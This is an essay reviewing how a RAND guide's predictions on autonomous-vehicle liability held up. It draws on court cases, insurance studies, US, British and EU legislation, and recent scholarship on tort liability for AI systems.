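In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

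In both cases, regulators acted after the cars failed. Lawsuits added to the cost of the crashes but do not seem to have caused the long delays. Regulation also slowed companies that had no comparable disaster. Zoox cleared its last federal hurdle to a paid service only in the summer of 2026, and regulators were investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab taxis broke existing safety standards, as Bode reported on Techdirt that September.

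Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Even if he is right, lawyers' political opposition to a technology differs from the guide's mechanism, in which a maker holds back a useful product because it expects to be sued.

The guide's greatest concern was about partial systems such as automatic brakes, but many new models had them by 2020. Tesla put the Cybercab on the streets of Austin after losing the *Benavides* trial. Some products may still have been delayed, since a company can shelve one on its lawyers' advice without leaving a public trace, and smaller firms may be more easily deterred than Tesla. But after twelve years, there is still no clear example of the delay the guide forecast.

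### RAND's later work on insurance

Anderson and his colleagues returned to the subject in July 2017 with a San Francisco workshop for insurers, lawyers on both sides, carmakers, regulators and consumer representatives. In *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2018) reported that insurers needed data from the cars to set prices, and that makers with powerful brands would hesitate to admit fault. The second point fits Tesla's conduct well. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. According to Electrek, Tesla had denied having crash data that an outside expert later retrieved.

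Stanley, Grisé and Anderson (2020) drew on interviews with 43 experts from 35 organizations for a larger study, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance*. They still expected automation to move liability toward manufacturers, but more gradually than the theory suggests. Insurers, unlike manufacturers, already have the staff and systems to settle enormous numbers of small claims, and few people with minor damage such as a dented bumper will start with a product-liability suit.

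Most of the experts interviewed rejected extending the existing state no-fault insurance systems, mainly because carmakers would have too little incentive to improve their cars. A large majority also dismissed a national no-fault scheme as impractical, since it would need an act of Congress and a government-run claims process. Most expected driverless cars to arrive in fleets, which insurers would cover much as they cover fleets today.

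Stanley and colleagues concluded that policymakers did not need to change insurance law fundamentally for the technology to advance. The guide had given the same advice, but insurers had an interest in this conclusion. The American Insurance Association, a trade group, and the insurer Travelers helped pay for the study, alongside pooled contributions to RAND's Institute for Civil Justice. The association's successor later signed the Chamber's brief for Tesla. The interviewees included plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups, so the findings do not reflect only the industry's views. Still, they record what experts expected in 2020, when few of those experts had seen a large driverless fleet operate.

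### State and federal law

The guide considered, but did not recommend, a rule that a human is always legally in control. States that allow driverless cars have generally needed a different rule. Florida's 2019 statute treats the automated system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is inside, and Texas's 2017 statute named the system's owner as the operator. These rules determine who is responsible for a traffic violation, but do not by themselves determine who must compensate an injured person.

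In 2026 two states considered going further, in opposite directions. Missouri's House Bills 2069 and 2208, as amended, would have assigned liability for both product defects and negligent operation of automated vehicles. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March, though its sponsor can file it again.

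The Reason Foundation, a free-market research group, opposed the Missouri bills in testimony that April. It argued that nobody had shown existing liability law to be inadequate, and that legislators should wait for litigation to expose specific gaps. The guide had given almost the same advice, but the foundation instead quoted a 2017 article by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. The testimony does not address the people hurt in the meantime, who may spend years in court finding out what the law is. The case for waiting is still reasonable, since a premature statute could keep the wrong rule in place for longer.

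Trucks are now part of the same dispute. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states were writing rules for driverless trucks in August 2026 amid public wariness and litigation. In May, a House committee had voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, which would set a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. The framework's central requirement, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), is a documented "safety case" showing that a vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

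The bill's safety standard resembles the guide's average-driver benchmark, but the guide's benchmark was a car "superior" to human drivers, while the bill accepts equal safety. The bill also compares automated vehicles with human-driven commercial vehicles instead of ordinary motorists. Neither Peters and colleagues nor *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by another law firm, Sidley, connects the standard to RAND.

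The more striking provision for liability gives the manufacturer of a highly automated commercial vehicle the duties of a human driver. Sidley reads this as treating the manufacturer as the driver. The bill also leaves strict liability and common-law defenses in place. If Congress enacts the bill, the shift the guide predicted will become federal law for trucks, without the limits on lawsuits that some in the industry wanted.

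The SELF DRIVE Act, a separate bill, would cover automated vehicles more generally. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted no. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had prepared a safety case, and from requiring their own crash reports. But it also provides that compliance with the bill's safety-case and reporting rules "does not exempt a person from liability at common law."

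That clause preserves tort claims in general but may not save every one. The Supreme Court blocked the air bag suit in 2000 even though the federal vehicle-safety statute already had similar wording, because the justices thought the claim conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule. A maker could try the same argument against a plaintiff who demanded a design that federal rules had left optional. Its chances would depend on whether regulators had wanted makers to have that choice, the question that separated the air bag case from the seat belt case in 2011.

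Courts have had little opportunity to apply those decisions to automated driving because federal regulators had not yet set detailed rules for how the cars must behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that regulators were still developing such rules in July 2026. The Chamber's brief for Tesla relies on Florida law and the constitutional limits on punitive damages, and does not list preemption among its issues. The guide's prediction that the Supreme Court would be cautious can be properly tested only when a maker can point to a federal standard and argue that a jury's verdict contradicts it.

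## The guide's tests in British, European and AI liability law

Neither of the guide's two tests, comparison with the average driver and weighing costs against benefits, became the legal standard in Britain or the European Union. The British aim is for automated cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, a higher standard than the average driver. The EU test is the safety people are entitled to expect. American courts can weigh costs and benefits when AI causes harm, but they did that for other products long before the guide. The average-driver benchmark had more success as an argument than as a legal standard, and RAND itself supported it with figures.

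### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the guide's co-author Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled 500 possible futures, varying how fast buyers switched to automated cars, how quickly the cars improved and how much people drove. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of these and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

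In RAND's main example, cars 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, drive 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the total falls to 580,000.

Very little of that gap comes from the safety of the first cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars drove 5 percent of the miles and were 10 percent safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185 lives a year. If they drove 80 percent of the miles and were 90 percent safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 26,640. Early release is valuable because it makes the larger saving happen sooner.

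The same arithmetic weakens the case for using the average driver as the benchmark. Cars 10 percent more dangerous than the average driver would cause 185 additional deaths a year at first, but that number is small compared with the lives saved if releasing them brought the larger safety gains forward by a few months. Kalra had already raised the possibility of such an early release with Congress. A regulator who insists on the average driver therefore needs another reason, such as a duty not to expose people to a machine worse than what it replaces.

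The gap also depends on how long the strict policy takes. In the example it takes 20 years, because the cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If a company could reach the same standard in three years through simulation and supervised testing, the gap would be far smaller.

Kalra did not treat the result as a rule, warning that a backlash after one bad crash could "grind the industry to a halt." She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.

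### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, gave Congress a much less favorable account of the average driver. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he pointed out that the American average of about one death per 100 million miles includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts and cars too old to have modern safety equipment.

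The guide links alcohol to 39 percent of crash deaths in 2011. If drivers who had been drinking covered almost none of the miles, the death rate for everyone else would be about 1.12 × 0.61 = 0.68 per 100 million miles, using the national rate that Kalra gave Congress. A car 10 percent safer than average would have a rate of 1.01, nearly 50 percent higher. This is a rough estimate, since alcohol did not cause all of those deaths, but a car could be clearly safer than the average driver and still much less safe than a sober one.

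Koopman also rejected the common claim that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes, which RAND had repeated in presenting Kalra and Groves's work. He argued that even where a human did make a mistake, a computer might make a different one, and cited driverless taxis that had run over charged fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, developed the further objection in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) that a fall in total deaths can conceal a shift of risk onto other people. If crashes in a city killed 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians each year, and automated cars changed those numbers to 50 and 25, total deaths would fall by a quarter while pedestrian deaths more than doubled.

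Koopman and Widen would judge each crash separately, holding the maker liable if an attentive, unimpaired human would have avoided it, whatever the fleet's overall record. A person who runs a red light cannot defeat a lawsuit by pointing to 20 years of good driving, and Koopman and Widen saw no reason to treat a computer differently. Koopman urged Congress to give makers the same duty of care as human drivers and to leave product liability as a last resort. A victim could then rely on proof that the car ran the light, and would not have to pay experts to find the fault in its software.

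His complaint about evidence holds up less well today. He told Congress in July 2023 that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety. Waymo's insurance claims have since provided good evidence on injuries, though not on deaths. But comparisons remain easy to get wrong. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study that Uber requested and that Anderson and Kalra co-wrote, found no standard definition of safety for these vehicles and warned that a fair comparison must cover the same roads, weather and light. A taxi fleet that stays off icy roads should have fewer crashes than the national average even if it drives no better.

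The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that delay also has victims, because people die in ordinary crashes while a safer car is waiting for approval. Nobody can identify these victims or sue on their behalf. Koopman answered that seat belts, automatic emergency braking and action against drunk driving could save lives more easily. That may be true, but a government can do all of those things and also allow automated cars.

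Much of this disagreement disappears if permission to sell a car and compensation for a crash have separate tests. A regulator has good reason to consider total deaths, including those that delaying approval would cause. A court deciding one injured person's claim can ask whether a careful driver would have avoided that crash. The guide proposed a single benchmark for both, partly because liability might keep useful cars off the market, but that concern is weaker for driverless cars that do crash less often than human drivers.

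### Britain's careful driver

British law does separate the two questions. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously and safely." The principles must be designed to keep automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." As 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, they must also be designed to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

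The first aim resembles the standard that British law already applies to people. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The second aim is closer to the guide because it concerns the total effect. A car that replaced only drunk drivers could make the roads safer without meeting the first aim. Cars that drove as well as a careful person could still fail to meet the second if people used them instead of trains, or if empty ones added traffic.

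The UK government's press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) promised "a higher standard than the average human driver." That phrase alone could describe the guide's benchmark, since RAND also asked for cars that were better than the average driver. The statute is stricter because its careful driver is never drunk or looking at a phone. How much stricter depends on the principles, which were still a draft when the government opened its *Automated vehicles* consultation (2026) that June. Other parts of the system are further along, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes the first provisions to take effect, which provide a legal basis for automated taxi and bus services.

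The British government consulted on the "competent and careful" driver standard as part of its plan *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025*, and in the *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* response it decided to keep the standard. The Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) cite that plan and a joint report by the law commissions. None of this establishes that the guide directly influenced the standard.

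An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the people injured, including anyone inside, and they need not prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can pay less to a victim who was partly to blame, and can limit what it pays an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. These last rules address owners, who the Driverless Future reviewer had complained were neglected.

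This resembles the no-fault option in the guide, because victims are paid without a long dispute over blame. It avoids much of the trial lawyers' objection to no-fault, because the insurer can still claim against the manufacturer. The pressure on manufacturers will depend on whether insurers make those claims, and for minor damage such as a dented bumper, they may decide that a dispute over software would cost more than it recovers.

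### The EU's path to a new directive

The European Parliament's research service shared RAND's worry about delay but gave the opposite advice. Its 2018 study, *A Common EU Approach to Liability Rules and Insurance for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated that adoption five years sooner could be worth about €148 billion. It concluded that the EU needed to revise its liability and insurance rules, and one of its options was a no-fault insurance scheme for automated vehicles.

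In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission widened the subject to AI in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that exposes the public to increased risk, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. Whoever had more control over the risk would be liable as the operator. For a driverless car, that might be the company that continuously supports its software, even if someone else owns the car.

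The experts also proposed a temporary human benchmark. Where an organization uses a machine in place of a human helper, a court would first judge the machine by the standard expected of the human. Once machines outperformed people, the court would compare it with other machines that the organization could be expected to use. This answers Hubbard's objection well, because the organization could no longer defend an outdated system merely by showing that humans were worse.

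In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have needed to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Two months later Mozilla (2025) still argued for a similar combination of fault-based liability, a lighter burden of proof for claimants and better access to evidence.

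The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) did become law. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so in early December no court had used it to decide a claim. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the developer liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose more. The court must then presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, in any of these situations:

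- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

American claimants can already demand documents from a manufacturer, so the disclosure rule changes more in Europe than it would in the United States. The presumption that backs up the rule is a stronger tool, because if a European manufacturer disobeyed a disclosure order by denying that it had crash data, as Tesla denied in *Benavides*, it would have to prove that its car was not defective.

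Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test differs sharply from the guide's comparison with a conventional car. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so is one of the factors in judging whether it is defective. That factor would count against RAND's automatic brake, which fails in one crash out of five, but would not settle the case by itself.

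Manufacturers get some protection from hindsight. A product is not defective merely because a better one, or a better version of its software, is available. But if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after selling it, for example by sending out software updates, the court can judge the product's safety as of the time that control ended. A manufacturer that sold a 70 percent system and then controlled its software for years could not rely on the standards that applied at launch. Like the rule that best answers Hubbard, this favors a company that launches early and keeps its cars up to date.

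The central test is much older than the guide and appears in the EU's 1985 directive, which Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So although the European debate covered several of the guide's options, any direct influence from RAND remains unproven.

### RAND returns to liability

RAND published two reports on American tort law and AI in 2024. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote the first, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, and none of them had worked on the guide. Karlyn Stanley, who co-wrote the guide, also wrote the second, *Liability for harms from AI systems*, with Smith and three others. Her work on both shows some continuity at RAND, but it does not show that either report relied on the guide.

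The first report discusses the cost-benefit test for deciding whether an AI system's design is defective. It also emphasizes ordinary negligence. Its key findings, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), state that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care, even if no legislature passes an AI law. Courts usually treat an industry's common practice as strong evidence of what care requires, so a developer that skips the safety testing its rivals do would be easier to sue.

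Ramakrishnan and his co-authors thought legal uncertainty might make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect their liability risks, whereas the guide had worried mainly about delay. They were also more open to legislation than the guide, suggesting that policymakers might clarify the law or set minimum safety requirements for especially dangerous work.

### AI without an average driver

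A benchmark based on human performance is hard to apply to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem" and discusses it as an objection to holding developers responsible whenever a model behaves in a way that would be negligent in a person. One of his examples is a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No group of humans does the same job, so a court would have no obvious human error rate to compare with the assistant's.

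Even where humans do the same job, the comparison can become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate will largely be the model's. The model could then never fall below the human standard, however bad its advice. This has not happened with cars so far because many people still drive without automation. Comparing AI with other machines instead, as the EU's experts proposed, would not necessarily help. Ramakrishnan saw no principled way to decide which models belong in the comparison, since they differ in design, computing power and the tools that other companies attach to them.

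The guide's concern about benefits that go to people other than the buyer applies better to AI models. Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument against strict liability for every misuse of a model. In his example, a model that teaches programming well may help thousands of people find work but also help one person rob a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft but earned little from the wider benefit, it might withhold a useful product. His examples of earlier scholarship include articles on self-driving cars by Mark Geistfeld and by Abraham and Rabin, but not the guide.

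The lack of compulsory insurance is a bigger practical problem. Britain could require insurers to pay crash victims first because drivers must already have cover. AI developers have no general duty to insure, so a victim's compensation may depend on what the company owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so under Learned Hand's formula a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if it costs less than that. But the company can lose only its $1 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and a purely self-interested company would spend no more than that on prevention.

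Insurers would also find AI risks harder to price than driving risks, for which they have records of billions of miles. Ramakrishnan noted that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that the risk is difficult to insure. There may still be a market. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) described cover for AI agents as a growth opportunity for insurers whose car business might shrink.

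Ramakrishnan concluded that liability needs to be combined with safety regulation, partly because a developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future lawsuit. For another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The specialists preferred voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

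Meanwhile, the American Law Institute is drafting principles on liability for physical harm caused by AI. The guide had argued that courts should look beyond the institute's 1998 restatement. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the project's reporters, who lead the drafting. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page also lists as participants James M. Anderson of RAND and Gary Marchant, whose warning opened the guide's liability chapter. The list does not describe Anderson's role, but it is the clearest documented link between the guide's lead author and the law now being developed for AI.
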